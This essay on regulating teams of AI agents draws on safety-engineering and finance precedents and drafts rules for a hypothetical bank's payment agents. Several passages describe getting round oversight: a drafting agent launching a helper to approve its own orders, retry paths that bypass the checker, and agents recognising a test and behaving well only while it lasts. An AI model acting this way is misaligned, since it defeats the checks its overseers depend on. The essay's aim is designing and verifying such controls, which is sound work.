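US regulations already govern how nuclear plants and stockbrokers structure certain systems, and engineers follow similar standards for industrial shutdown systems and aircraft. Some of these rules depend on engineers being able to count component failures, which makes them hard to apply to language models. Others require a simple, trusted check before a dangerous action and place few requirements on whatever produces the action, so a team of agents could satisfy them much more easily.

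### Redundancy in IEC 61508

IEC 61508 is a general standard for electronic systems that designers rely on to carry out safety functions, such as closing a valve when the pressure in a tank gets too high. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published the current edition in 2010. Each safety function is assigned one of four safety integrity levels (SILs), based on an analysis of the hazard. Each step up from SIL 1 to SIL 4 reduces the allowed chance of failure roughly tenfold.

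The hardware's calculated probability of failure must be low enough for the target SIL, and its architecture must tolerate enough faults. Lundteigen and Rausand explain in *Extension to Chapter 2. Architectural Constraints* that the weaker of these two results limits the SIL a designer can claim. If the calculation supports SIL 3 but the architecture supports only SIL 2, the designer can claim only SIL 2. This prevents designers from using optimistic failure data to justify an architecture that is too simple.

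The architectural requirement depends on three properties of the hardware.

- Hardware fault tolerance is the number of dangerous faults that the system can suffer and still do its job. If any k of n sensors are enough to trigger a shutdown, it is n − k.
- The safe failure fraction is the share of a component's failures that are either safe or detected. If S is the rate of safe failures, DD the rate of dangerous failures that the system detects and DU the rate of dangerous failures that it misses, the fraction is (S + DD) / (S + DD + DU).
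- A component is type A if engineers know all the ways it can fail, can fully determine how it behaves when faulty, and have dependable data on its failures. Anything else is type B.

The table gives the highest level that a designer can claim for type B components.

| Safe failure fraction | Tolerates no faults | Tolerates one fault | Tolerates two faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 60% | Not allowed | SIL 1 | SIL 2 |
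| 60% to below 90% | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 |
| 90% to below 99% | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |
| 99% or more | SIL 3 | SIL 4 | SIL 4 |

Suppose a type B pressure sensor has 1,000 failures per billion hours of use. Of these, 500 are safe, 350 are dangerous but its self-tests detect them, and 150 are dangerous and go unnoticed. The safe failure fraction is (500 + 350) / 1,000, or 85%. A single sensor can then support only SIL 1. For SIL 2, the designer needs an arrangement that tolerates one fault, such as two sensors that can each trigger the shutdown, or three with a majority vote. Alternatively, if better self-tests detected another 50 of the dangerous failures, the fraction would reach 90% and a single sensor would be enough.

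*The Architectural Constraint Blind Side*, a blog post by exida, which certifies safety equipment, describes a designer who used certified devices with built-in redundancy and still failed the assessment. If two sensors have to agree before a SIL 2 shutdown, the design may need four generic sensors, three certified ones or only two with very good diagnostics.

The standard is not itself law. The foreword to IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), a draft of the next edition of Part 2, describes IEC publications as recommendations and leaves certification to independent bodies. But IEC (2022) notes that safety regulators use international standards to decide what counts as accepted good practice. A company that ignored the table could therefore have to justify that decision after an accident.

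It is much less clear how many accidents the table has prevented. Lundteigen and Rausand ask what the relationship between fault tolerance, safe failures and SILs is based on, and whether prescriptive rules like this one can give false comfort. They still consider architectural constraints useful for preserving good practice.

### Separate protection systems in nuclear plants

A nuclear plant has control systems, which keep the reactor running as its operators want, and a protection system, which acts when the reactor approaches unsafe conditions. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires a degree of separation between the two under Criterion 24 of the *General Design Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants*, part of the Code of Federal Regulations. These criteria set minimum requirements for water-cooled power reactors. Applicants for a construction permit or a design certification must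 meet them or identify and justify any departure.

Criterion 24 allows the protection and control systems to share a component only if the protection system would still meet all its requirements after that component failed. One of those requirements is that no single failure may disable protection. For example, a reactor might have four temperature sensors, any two of which can trigger a shutdown, and its control system might also use one of them. If the shared sensor fails, three are left, so the shutdown still works if one more fails. A design with only three sensors would break the rule, because losing the shared one would leave two, and both would have to work.

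The criteria count several failures with one cause as a single failure. If a regulator applied the same definition to the invented bank, a faulty update that made three checking agents miss the same forged invoice would be a single failure. Three checkers running on the same model would therefore not satisfy the rule, however many votes it required.

Other criteria require the protection system to fail into a safe state, or another state the applicant shows to be acceptable, if it loses power or is disconnected. Designers must use different kinds of components or principles of operation "to the extent practical". The reactor also needs two independent systems for controlling the nuclear reaction, built on different design principles, one of which must use control rods.

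The NRC's criteria list matters that still need work, including systematic, simultaneous failures of redundant parts. Applicants have to consider these matters anyway. A regulator could take the same approach to mistakes that language models share, even though nobody yet knows how to limit them to a precise figure.

The NRC reviews a plant's compliance before the plant operates. It says its staff compare the instrumentation and control systems with the design criteria and with technical standards that the regulations incorporate, such as IEEE 603. The applicable edition depends partly on when the plant got its licence, so an old plant does not automatically have to rebuild to meet a newer standard. The NRC can also accept an alternative that provides acceptable quality and safety, or waive a requirement that would cause hardship without enough benefit.

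The requirement also varies with the danger. In guidance for reactors that do not generate power, such as those at universities, the NRC assumes that most can operate at acceptably small risk without separating their protection systems from other systems. High-power test reactors may still need the separation. This is a good precedent for applying a mandate to a bank's $1 million payments but not its $100 payments.

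Researchers would struggle to measure the effect of separation alone, because serious reactor accidents are rare and each plant has many other safeguards that could have prevented one.

### A trusted backup for aircraft

Aircraft software usually has to meet demanding development standards, which is difficult for some complex functions and off-the-shelf products. *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269, 2021), from the American standards organisation ASTM, offers a different approach called run-time assurance. The complex function controls the aircraft while a simpler, trusted monitor checks that the aircraft stays within safe limits. If it is about to leave them, the monitor hands control to a trusted backup.

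Only the trusted parts need the usual level of assurance, which is set by a safety assessment. The designer must also work out the safe limits. Suppose a drone flies towards the edge of its permitted area at 20 metres per second and the backup can slow it by 4 metres per second every second. Stopping takes 20² / (2 × 4) = 50 metres. If switching to the backup takes half a second, the drone covers another 10 metres first, so the monitor must act at least 60 metres from the edge.

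An aircraft developer can choose to use the ASTM standard F3269 when a design includes a function that the developer cannot assure in the usual way. The first edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2017), describes itself as guidance for giving evidence to a civil aviation authority, which then decides whether the evidence is good enough. F3269 is therefore a weaker precedent for a mandate than the nuclear criteria, although regulators have taken part in its development. Employees of the Federal Aviation Administration and Boeing helped write the paper by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues that explains the thinking behind the revised standard.

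Public evidence on whether F3269 has reduced accidents seems scarce. The monitor has the same weakness as the bank's release program, since it can enforce only limits somebody has defined.

### Risk controls at stockbrokers

The closest precedent for the bank's payments is Rule 15c3-5, which the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2010. It applies to brokers and dealers that can send orders directly to an exchange or let their customers do so. These firms must have controls that check orders before they reach the market. The controls must be reasonably designed to block orders that exceed the firm's credit or capital limits, appear erroneous or break trading rules.

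*Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (Federal Register, 2010) requires brokers and dealers to keep these controls under their "direct and exclusive control", with limited exceptions. A high-speed trading customer therefore can't simply supply its own checks and loosen them when they interfere with its trading. The rule is prescriptive about who controls the checks but management-based about what they should block, since each firm chooses its own limits.

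Firms show compliance through documented procedures, regular reviews and an annual certification by the chief executive. Nobody has to approve the controls before trading begins. In August 2012, this left a serious gap undiscovered at Knight Capital, a large American trading firm.

Knight's system for routing orders had a known coding defect that stopped it detecting when it had filled an order. UNSW's *SEC charges Knight Capital with violations of market access rule* reports that, while trying to fill 212 customer orders, the system sent more than 4 million orders in the first 45 minutes of trading, or about 1,500 a second. According to Courthouse News, citing the SEC's order, Knight was left with unwanted positions of about $3.5 billion in shares it had bought and $3.15 billion in shares it had sold short. It lost over $460 million.

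Knight had a tool for monitoring risk, but Quimbee's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* notes that the firm had not linked it to order entry, so orders did not stop automatically when Knight exceeded its capital limits. Trading continued while staff looked for the cause. A rule for a team of agents therefore has to specify that the checker can block an action, and somebody has to test that it does.

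The SEC (2013) found that Knight had inadequate safeguards and had not properly reviewed whether its controls worked. Knight agreed to pay $12 million in the first enforcement action under the rule. The penalty was less than 3% of what the firm had lost, so the loss was probably the stronger warning to other brokers.

Problems continued long after the Knight case. In 2021, a review by FINRA, the body through which American brokers regulate themselves, found that some member firms had inappropriate capital limits, some weren't sure what their limits were, and some relied on vendors' tools without understanding them. These failures show that compliance was incomplete, but they don't show how many bad orders the controls stopped, and a blocked order attracts much less attention than a failed control.

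### Failure rates, stable components and safe states

The four precedents make different demands on the systems they cover.

| Precedent | Known failure rates | Stable components | A safe state or limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 table | Needed for every component | Needed throughout | Usually a shutdown |
| Nuclear criteria | Less central, because the design must survive any single failure | Needed in the protection system | A safe state, or another acceptable one |
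| ASTM F3269 | Needed mainly for the trusted parts | Needed mainly for the trusted parts | Safe limits and a trusted backup |
| SEC Rule 15c3-5 | Not needed for the trading software | Not needed for the trading software | Limits beyond which the firm blocks orders |

A bank can measure how often its checking agent makes mistakes on a set of test orders, but the result may not hold for next month's invoices, especially if a forger is looking for the agent's weaknesses. A language model is also a type B component, since nobody can list all the ways it might fail or fully determine how it will behave when it fails.

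Even with good measurements, the IEC table could give absurd results. Suppose the checking agent sees 10,000 orders, of which 100 are bad, and it wrongly rejects 5% of the good ones and wrongly approves 5% of the bad ones. It makes 495 safe errors and 5 dangerous ones, so 99% of its errors are safe, and the table would allow this single agent to support SIL 3. But it misses one bad order in 20, which is good enough only for SIL 1. If it rejected twice as many good orders, its safe failure fraction would rise further, even if it caught no more bad ones.

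The separate limit on the probability of failure would prevent the bank from claiming SIL 3. But the calculation supports Lundteigen and Rausand's doubts about the safe failure fraction, which they note is only a relative measure. IEC designed the table for random hardware failures, and the standard deals with software mainly through requirements on methods, tools and procedures.

The table probably also overstates the benefit of redundant agents. Under a rule that Lundteigen and Rausand describe for combining different components, tolerating one more fault raises the permitted level by one, which represents roughly a tenfold reduction in risk. Suppose that two checking agents must both approve an order, each wrongly approves 5% of bad orders, and 30% of those failures are shared. The pair lets through 0.015 + 0.035², or about 1.6%, of bad orders, which is only three times better than one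 checker. For a tenfold improvement, the two could share no more than about 5% of their failures. The new draft of Part 2 adds requirements on common-cause failure, which would matter a great deal for a panel of language models.

AI models are also less stable than conventional components. A pressure sensor wears out in ways that engineers have studied for years, while a supplier can replace or withdraw the model behind an agent within months. IEC 61508 has an alternative route that does not use the safe failure fraction, but it requires extensive data from real use. At 100 large payments each working day, a bank would take about 12 years to collect the 300,000 failure-free results needed to show a failure rate below 1 in 100,000. The bank could keep the model unchanged by running an open-weight model itself, but the invoices and the people trying to forge them would still change.

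Embedded Computing Design's *ISO 8800 Is Coming to Your Next Platform Program* (2026) argues that the main safety standard for road vehicles assumed software that always gives the same output for the same input. Machine learning fails less predictably, so the usual methods of injecting faults and calculating how many the system detects do not fully apply. ISO 8800, a newer standard for AI in vehicles, requires teams to define the conditions in which the AI should operate safely, enforce them while it runs, and provide evidence of safe behaviour across representative real conditions. A bank could apply the same idea by sending any invoice in an unfamiliar format or language to a member of staff.

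Whether a team has a safe state depends on the task. The bank can usually hold a payment order while someone investigates, although a late payment may breach a contract. Knight could have stopped sending orders, but it would still have owned unwanted shares. An aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, so F3269 requires a backup that can fly it. In the sepsis experiment, sending every patient home would have been deadly, and treating everyone would have exceeded the budget. A real hospital would need enough doctors to take over, even when the system handed over many patients at once.

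These precedents suggest when a structural mandate is workable. The dangerous action has to pass through a point where some mechanism can stop it. That mechanism should be simple enough to test thoroughly and should keep working when the complicated part of the system fails. There must also be an acceptable state to fall back to, and someone has to check that the arrangement works in practice. The bank's release program could meet all these conditions, but a safety lead that has to judge the work of eight coding agents would not be simple enough.

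### Functional-safety standards for AI

Standards bodies are extending functional safety to AI. ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), distinguishes three uses of AI. Designers can put AI inside a safety function, use conventional safety functions to protect against equipment that AI controls, or use AI to help develop safety functions. At the bank, the checking agent is an AI inside a safety function, while the release program is a conventional safeguard against the team's errors. If the bank relies on the checking agent alone, it needs much stronger evidence that the agent's model is reliable.

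TR 5469 is a technical report, so it describes methods and risks without setting requirements. ISO and IEC plan to replace it with TS 22440, a series of technical specifications.

- Part 1 will contain requirements. ISO/IEC registered the project in May 2024.
- Part 2 will contain guidance. The scope that ISO/IEC proposed includes architectures and keeps the three uses of AI from TR 5469.
- Part 3 will give examples of application. ISO/IEC closed the comment period on a committee draft in April 2026.

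The scope covers AI technology in general and machine learning in detail, but it does not specifically address teams of language-model agents. A regulator could use the series as a starting point for the release program, but would need other evidence to decide how many checking agents a bank should have or how different their models should be.

The next edition of IEC 61508 will do little to fill that gap. The vote on Part 1 is due to close on 13 November 2026 (IEC, 2026). The new text clarifies how AI fits into the standard's scope, but it limits the related requirements to hazard analysis and refers readers elsewhere for guidance. It also adds requirements for the independence of safety assessors.

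Apart from the hazard analysis, IEC 61508 sets no requirements for deliberate attacks and refers readers to separate security standards. That division is easier to justify for pressure sensors, which mostly fail because of wear or bad installation, than for a payment agent, which reads documents from strangers, some of whom may be trying to steal from the bank.

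## Turning a structure into an enforceable requirement

A legislator who wants the invented bank to have separate approval for large payments must write a rule that a bank can follow and an inspector can apply. The rule must state which tasks trigger it, what counts as a separate agent and how to tell whether a checker is "independent". Loose wording on any of these points would let a bank comply without making its payments any safer.

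### The trigger

A rule could apply to certain sectors, to tasks that could cause severe harm, to actions that are hard to reverse, or to agents that work for a long time without human approval. The table applies a simple version of each trigger to six tasks.

| Task | Banking sector | Above $1 million | Hard to reverse | Over 100 actions without approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A bank's agents pay a supplier $1.2 million | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
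| A property company's agents pay a builder $1.2 million | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| A bank's agents pay a customer a $40 refund | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| A bank's agent changes an account number in the register of payees | Yes | No | No | No |
| A bank's agent designs a poster for the staff canteen | Yes | No | No | No |
| A bank's agent reads 500 old contracts overnight and summarises them | Yes | No | No | Yes |

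A list of sectors is the easiest way to decide when the requirement applies, but it covers low-stakes uses in listed sectors, such as making a canteen poster, and misses high-stakes uses elsewhere, such as at a property company. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) proposes a finer test, which sorts the intended uses of AI into two tiers. High-risk uses would require human intervention, while users could decide for themselves about low-risk ones.

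Severity is easy to judge for payments because the amount is on the order. For most other tasks, somebody has to predict the harm, and people do this differently. *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (2025) notes that EU countries vary considerably in how they measure food-safety risks, even though they follow the same regulations. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) objects that risk-based rules assume regulators can list the harms in advance, whereas in open systems the risk comes from interactions. The change to the register, for example, moves no money, but it could send the next payment to a thief.

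Chemical safety rules avoid much of this guesswork. Coglianese and Lazer describe American rules that apply to any firm using more than a specified amount of a listed chemical. An inspector can measure the amount without predicting an explosion.

A trigger based on irreversibility covers the $40 refund but not the change to the register, since someone could change the number back. Reversibility can also depend on timing. A deleted file is recoverable until the backup expires, and a wrong payment may be recoverable until the recipient spends it.

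*AI Agents Should be Regulated* (Osogami, 2025) argues for a trigger based on autonomy. Regulators would limit how many actions an agent can take in a row, and raise the limit by a step only when experience shows that slightly shorter sequences carry very low risk. Osogami is concerned that long sequences of well-planned actions could lead to human extinction. A payment takes only a few actions, so this trigger would miss most of the bank's dangerous actions.

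Osogami prefers counting actions to measuring the computing power used to train a model. The EU AI Act uses training compute as one of the criteria for its strictest duties on general-purpose models. Agents get much of their reasoning ability from computation they do while working, which training figures leave out. Measuring that computation is also difficult, because agents can save results and reuse them, so it's unclear where one run ends. A limit on actions has a similar weakness, since an agent could stop after 100 actions and leave notes for another agent to continue.

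Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, would instead measure a model's agency from its internal activity and limit it for each field of use. They define agency by how rigid the model's preferences are, how independently it works and how persistently it pursues a goal. They acknowledge that the approach still needs empirical testing. It also requires access to the model's internals, which a bank that rents its model usually lacks.

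For the bank, the best trigger is probably a short list of actions: payments above $1 million, any payment that takes the day's total to one payee above $1 million, and every change to the register. To decide which other actions belong on such a list, a regulator could borrow a test from Coglianese and Crum's *Leashes, not guardrails* (2025). They ask whether a person doing a similar task would warrant regulation and, if not, whether the AI adds a new risk.

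### Counting agents

A rule that requires three agents is surprisingly easy to satisfy, because a bank could claim that any of these designs has three.

| Design | Separate contexts | Separate permissions | Different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model plays all three roles in a single conversation | No | No | No |
| Three copies of one model share a login | Yes | No | No |
| Three copies of one model have their own permissions | Yes | Yes | No |
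| Three different models share a login | Yes | No | Yes |
| Three different models have their own permissions | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If three different models share a login, any of them could release a payment alone. Giving three copies of one model separate permissions would prevent this, although all three might miss the same forged invoice. The rule should therefore specify the property it requires rather than a number of agents. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that tool access, permissions and the operating environment shape how agents perform, and that these are choices made in deployment. This is a good reason to put the duty on the bank as well as the company that developed the model.

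The number of agents can also change during a task. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026), a study from Queen Mary University of London, notes that an agent can recruit other agents. The bank could have three agents at nine o'clock and twelve by noon. If the rule requires only that "a different agent" approve each order, the drafting agent could launch a helper and ask it for approval.

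To prevent this, the rule could treat an agent and everything it launches or recruits as one party. Let root(x) be the department that authorised the first agent in the chain leading to agent x. The rule would then require

root(drafter) ≠ root(approver).

An orchestrator that launched both agents would fail this test, because both chains would lead back to the same department. Agents could still launch as many helpers as they needed, and the bank would not have to report a new total each time.

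### Tests for "separate", "independent" and "review"

According to a report for ACUS (2024), the US agency that studies administrative procedure, common terms in AI governance, such as "fair" and "safe", lack proper operational definitions. The terms in a structural mandate need operational definitions too.

Two parties are separate if neither can complete a payment alone. An inspector can test this by logging in as the drafting agent and checking that attempts to approve an order and to release one both fail.

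Independence is harder to test. The rule needs one limit on how many bad orders both checkers miss and another on how many each checker misses. If it only limited the orders both miss, to 10 out of 1,000 for example, a pair could pass even if one checker missed 8 and the other approved everything, because they would miss only 8 together. Limiting the correlation between their mistakes would not be enough either, because two poor checkers can make uncorrelated mistakes. If each independently missed 30% of bad orders, both would miss about 90 out of 1,000.

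The ACUS report warns that human review of automated decisions is not always meaningful, and the same is true of review by an agent. A checking agent that approved every order within a second would still leave complete records. The rule should require the reviewer to examine the complete order, and should state what to compare it with and what share of deliberately inserted false orders the reviewer must catch. A reviewer that rejected every order would pass this test, but the bank has its own reasons to avoid that.

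### When each kind of rule works

Coglianese and Lazer base the choice between prescriptive, performance-based and management-based rules on whether the regulator can measure the result cheaply and whether firms have similar operations and fairly stable technology.

| | Firms are alike and their technology is stable | Firms differ or their technology changes |
|---|---|---|
| The result is easy to measure | Prescriptive or performance-based | Performance-based |
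| The result is hard to measure | Prescriptive | Management-based |

Coglianese and Lazer present this as general guidance, and the best choice still depends on the particular problem.

Coglianese has since applied this reasoning to AI and concluded that prescriptive rules suit it poorly. He argues in *How to Regulate Artificial Intelligence* (The Regulatory Review, 2024) that regulators will almost never have the capacity to tell firms exactly how to design, train and use their algorithms. Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Regulating Multifunctionality*, compare a general-purpose model to a Swiss army knife, whose uses nobody can list in advance. They think performance standards can work when a model does one narrow, well-defined job. For everything else, they favour management-based rules combined with audits.

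Some evidence from other fields supports that preference. Coglianese and Crum cite research that found fewer foodborne illnesses after the United States required food companies to plan for hazards, and less toxic air pollution in states that required firms to plan how to prevent it. They add that good results are never guaranteed.

Their case against prescriptive rules is weaker for the bank's payments than for AI in general. A payments rule does not have to specify how anyone builds a model. Payment orders have much the same fields at every bank, so one requirement for the final release could suit them all. The agents that prepare the orders differ more between banks and change quickly, so a management-based rule suits that part of the process better.

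### A prescriptive draft

> For every outgoing payment above $1 million, one agent must prepare the order and an independent agent must review and approve it.

The bank could comply by running a second copy of the drafting agent with instructions to approve any correctly formatted order. Both copies could share a login that can release money. An inspector would find two agents and an approval for every payment.

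A repaired version could read as follows.

> No payment above $1 million may leave the bank until a party other than the one that prepared it has approved it. An agent and every agent it launches or recruits are one party. A program that neither party can alter must block any payment without an approval. The approving party must compare the payee, account and amount with records that the preparing party cannot change. It must catch at least 90% of the false orders used to test it.

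The trigger would also need to include the daily total and changes to the register. This version is longer, but it allows the approver to be an agent, an ordinary program or a person. It also closes the gap Knight Capital left by failing to connect its risk monitor to its order system.

### A performance-based draft

> No more than one in 100,000 outgoing payments above $1 million may go to the wrong account.

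This draft lets the bank choose any structure, but misdirected payments are too rare to measure quickly. At 100 large payments on each of 250 working days, a bank that just met the limit would misdirect about one payment every four years. A bank five times worse would still have no misdirected payments in 29% of years, while the bank that just met the limit would have at least one in 22% of years. A single year's record is therefore weak evidence of whether either bank meets the limit.

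A regulator could use a standard test instead, but firms tend to design for the test. The Regulatory Review's *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (2015) recounts that regulators once tested airbags with dummies the size of an average man. The airbags therefore inflated at speeds suited to a person of that size, and regulators later required tests with dummies of several sizes.

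Some firms go further and cheat. Volkswagen evaded American limits on diesel emissions for seven years, according to The Regulatory Review's *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards*. Coglianese and Nash, in *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation*, describe a similar scandal about 20 years earlier, in which the leading makers of heavy diesel engines agreed to pay $83 million. An AI system may also game a test without anyone at the firm intending it. Osogami warns that agents may recognise a test and behave well only while it lasts.

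Guidance can weaken the rule further. Reed and colleagues note that a duty to achieve a result looks absolute, but if a firm followed the regulator's guidance and still fell short, the regulator often asks it only to fix the problem for the future. In practice, the firm then needs to show little more than due diligence.

A repaired version would measure something more frequent.

> At most 1% of false payment orders may pass the bank's final check. Each quarter, and after any model change, an outside tester must insert at least 300 new false orders among the real ones. If any of them passes, the bank must send all large payments to staff until it fixes the fault. Following official guidance does not excuse a failed test.

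If none of 300 false orders passes, the regulator can be 95% confident that the team lets through less than 1% of false orders. If one order in 1,000 is false, a 1% rate means one wrong payment per 100,000 orders, which is the original limit. The bank would need a team that does much better than 1%, because even one that let through only 0.1% of false orders would fail about one test in four.

*The Agentic Regulator* (2025) argues that a single validation before launch is inadequate for agents, so the test should be repeated. Mixing false orders with real ones makes the test harder to recognise. The tester would still have to keep up with real thieves, because their next forgery may be very different from the last 300.

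### A management-based draft

> A bank that uses AI agents for outgoing payments above $1 million must analyse how those payments could go wrong, choose suitable controls and document both.

The bank could buy a template that lists "model error" as a risk and "human oversight" as the control, then never use it. Coglianese and Crum warn that firms may "go through the motions" if nobody audits them. Even a serious plan may achieve little if the law doesn't require the firm to follow it. Coglianese and Lazer give the example of a Massachusetts law that required firms to plan how to use fewer toxic chemicals but not to carry out their plans.

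This kind of rule can also discourage firms from looking for problems. Reed and colleagues explain that careful monitoring produces evidence a regulator can use against the firm, while a firm that monitors very little can plausibly claim ignorance.

Food-safety law suggests a better draft. Under a system called Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points, a meat processor must identify each point where it can remove or reduce a hazard. It sets a limit for each point, monitors it and states in advance what it will do if the limit is exceeded. The company chooses the limits, but inspectors can read its records and take their own samples. A similar payments rule might say:

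The bank must identify each point where it can prevent or detect a wrong payment, set a measurable limit on errors there, and follow its own plan. If errors exceed a limit, staff must take over until the bank has corrected the cause. An outside auditor must test the controls every year. The regulator must reduce the penalty for any fault that the bank finds and reports itself.

A bank could still choose lenient limits, as some American brokers did under the SEC's rule, so the auditor would need the power to challenge the limits as well as check that the bank keeps to them.

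The repaired drafts are much more alike than the originals, because the prescriptive one now includes a detection rate and the management-based one includes outside tests. This fits the view of Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead, quoted by the Mercatus Center, that design and performance standards are the two ends of a spectrum.

A regulator can also combine them. Coglianese and Crum accept narrow prescriptive rules alongside a management-based one when the best practice for a specific problem is clear. For example, a law might require a chatbot to offer a crisis line to someone who asks about self-harm. Blocking unapproved payments seems just as clear a best practice. A payments law could prescribe the release program and separate authority, let the bank arrange the other agents, and have the whole system tested with false orders.

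### Obsolescence

A structure that suits today's models may be a poor choice for later ones, especially since the benefits of agent teams have often shrunk as models improved. Suppose the drafting agent gets one payment order in 1,000 wrong, and the checking agent catches 95% of those mistakes but wrongly rejects 5% of good orders. At 25,000 orders a year, the checker stops about 24 mistakes and delays about 1,250 good orders, or roughly 50 delays for each mistake it stops. If a later drafting agent gets only one order in 100,000 wrong, there are more than 5,000 delays for each mistake stopped.

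An outdated checker might still be worthwhile if a delay takes a few minutes of staff time and a mistake costs $1 million. It would also still guard against forged invoices, which remain a risk even if the drafting agent gets better at copying account numbers. The cost of an outdated checker is therefore a fairly weak objection for large payments.

The stronger objection is that a mandate might forbid a safer design. One agent that had to collect signed evidence from several separate services could be safer than two agents reading the same invoice, but a rule requiring two agents would prohibit it. Even when a better method is legal, firms may stop looking for it. Coglianese and Lazer note that companies required to install pollution controls may rely on them instead of changing production to use fewer polluting chemicals. Similarly, a bank might pay for a compulsory second agent and neglect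 errors in its register of payees.

A rule about results can also become outdated. Coglianese and Crum expect both prescriptive rules and performance standards to decay as AI develops. A 1% limit on false orders might look strict now and very lax in five years. Requirements about who can release money should last longer, because they do not depend on how good the models are.

### Lock-in

Mandating a fixed design also favours large firms and firms that already use it. If the required tests and audits cost $500,000 a year, a bank making 25,000 large payments a year would pay $20 per payment, while one making 1,000 would pay $500. A software supplier whose product already complies also gains an advantage, and has a strong incentive to lobby against changing the rule. Trade law can also restrict design rules that keep out foreign products.

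If every bank must use the same structure, they may all share its weaknesses. Reed and colleagues worry that agents built on similar models will behave alike and cause sudden movements in financial markets. A compulsory design could make agents even more alike. However, a simple rule that blocks unapproved payments would add much less to this risk than a rule that specified the agents themselves.

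### Expiry dates, revisable standards and equivalent designs

A legislature could make the rule expire after, say, three years unless lawmakers renew it. This forces a review but doesn't guarantee a careful one. Lawmakers might renew the rule automatically or let a useful protection lapse during a political dispute. Banks might also delay expensive changes if they expected the rule to expire. It would be safer to put an expiry date only on the details that age fastest, such as any required number of checkers, and keep the ban on unapproved payments permanent.

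Another reply is to put the details in a technical standard, which a standards body can revise without new legislation. But these bodies can be slow. The current edition of IEC 61508, for example, is 16 years old. Large firms can also spare more staff for committee work, so relying on standards could make lock-in worse. A financial regulator with the power to amend its own rules might act faster.

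The most direct answer is to let a bank use a different structure if it shows the alternative is equally safe. The NRC already accepts some alternatives for nuclear plants. Reed and colleagues describe a comparable choice in the EU's AI Act, under which a developer can follow an official standard or have its system assessed separately.

Showing that two designs are equally safe is practical only if failures are common enough to measure. The same 300-order test would be enough if the required structure lets through 1% of false orders, but the test would have to be impractically large if it lets through one in 100,000. Tests with forged invoices also would not measure other dangers, such as payments to companies under sanctions.

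A trial could reduce these risks. Fruits and Sperry (2025), of the International Center for Law & Economics, want American agencies to use waivers, pilot programmes and conditional approvals to permit more AI and gather data on it. They cite the Commercial Space Launch Amendments Act of 2004 as a successful precedent. They want to remove barriers to AI, but a cautious regulator could use the same tools. For example, the bank could run the new structure alongside the required one for six months and release a payment only when both approved it. The disagreements would show which structure caught more mistakes, and no payment would have less protection than before.

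This arrangement largely answers the objection about obsolescence, if the regulator has enough skilled staff to judge the results. It answers the objection about lock-in less well, because a large bank can afford a six-month trial more easily than a small one. The regulator could narrow that gap by publishing each alternative it accepts, with its test results. Other banks could then adopt the design without paying for a full trial, though they would still have to test it with their own models and orders.

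## Checking that a deployed team has the required structure

A bank can describe a compliant structure to its regulator and run something different. An inspector must therefore check whether the declared design meets the rule, whether the running system matches that design, and whether the required parts work. Software can check a design in under a second, but showing that a checking agent rarely fails may take tens of thousands of test orders.

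### Searching the design for a way around the checker

An inspector can draw the invented bank's design as a graph, with an arrow wherever one part has permission to pass an order to another. The table lists the arrows.

| From | To | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Client's request | Drafting agent | None |
| Drafting agent | Checking agent | The order is complete |
| Checking agent | Release program | The checking agent approves |
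| Checking agent | Member of staff | The checking agent rejects |
| Member of staff | Checking agent | The member of staff has corrected the order |
| Release program | Payment network | The approval is valid |

*Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple way to find a path that bypasses approval. The software deletes the approval points from the graph, starts at the entry and follows every remaining arrow. If it can still reach a sensitive tool, the design has a bypass. At the bank, once the checking agent is deleted, the client's request can reach only the drafting agent, so the design passes.

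Now suppose a developer adds a retry service for orders held up by network faults. The drafting agent can send orders to the service, which passes them straight to the release program. The search finds the path from the request through the drafting agent and the retry service to the release program, and the software reports it. A test of the running system might miss this path if no network fault occurred at the time.

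This search shows that every order reaches the checking agent, but not that the agent approves it. If staff could send rejected orders straight to the release program, deleting the checking agent would also cut the path through the staff, and the faulty design would pass. Deleting only the arrow for approved orders is better, because the search can then find the path from the checking agent through the staff to the release program.

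Structural checks are fast enough to be practical. Xavier and colleagues' checks took about 105 milliseconds on a graph with 5,000 steps, and their 18 sample workflows had at most 12 steps each. Ten of the samples had no human approval step, but this doesn't show how often real workflows lack one, because the researchers wrote the samples themselves and included deliberate faults.

The software reads the graph from code written for four agent frameworks, which is safer than relying on a diagram the bank drew for the inspector. However, it can mislabel a step. For example, in one framework it recognises a human reviewer by the word "human" in the step's name, so an inspector would have to confirm by hand which step is the checker.

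A team can have a different kind of fault, in which every payment order goes through the checking agent but the drafting agent can edit the register of payees that the checking agent relies on. *FAVA* (2026) attaches labels to data and follows them through a graph of permissions. To look for this fault, an inspector could label everything the drafting agent can change, then see whether the label reaches the records the checking agent relies on. The method guarantees that an accepted graph obeys the rules the inspector encoded, but not that the graph is complete.

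*Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses separate graphs for who can send messages, who can authorise an action and who can carry it out. It uses these graphs to calculate the smallest number of signers an attacker must compromise to get a false claim approved. The number is one if there is a single checking agent, and two if any two of three checkers must sign. The calculation assumes that each signer has its own credential, so three checkers that share a login give no more protection than one.

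None of these methods predicts what an agent will try to do. *SoK* (2025), a review of research on agents' permissions, proves that no program can decide, for every possible agent, whether that agent will stay within a fixed set of permissions. The proof uses an agent that simulates an arbitrary computer program, so predicting its behaviour would require knowing whether any given program will ever finish, which is impossible in general. The graph search avoids this problem because it checks only what the bank's systems allow.

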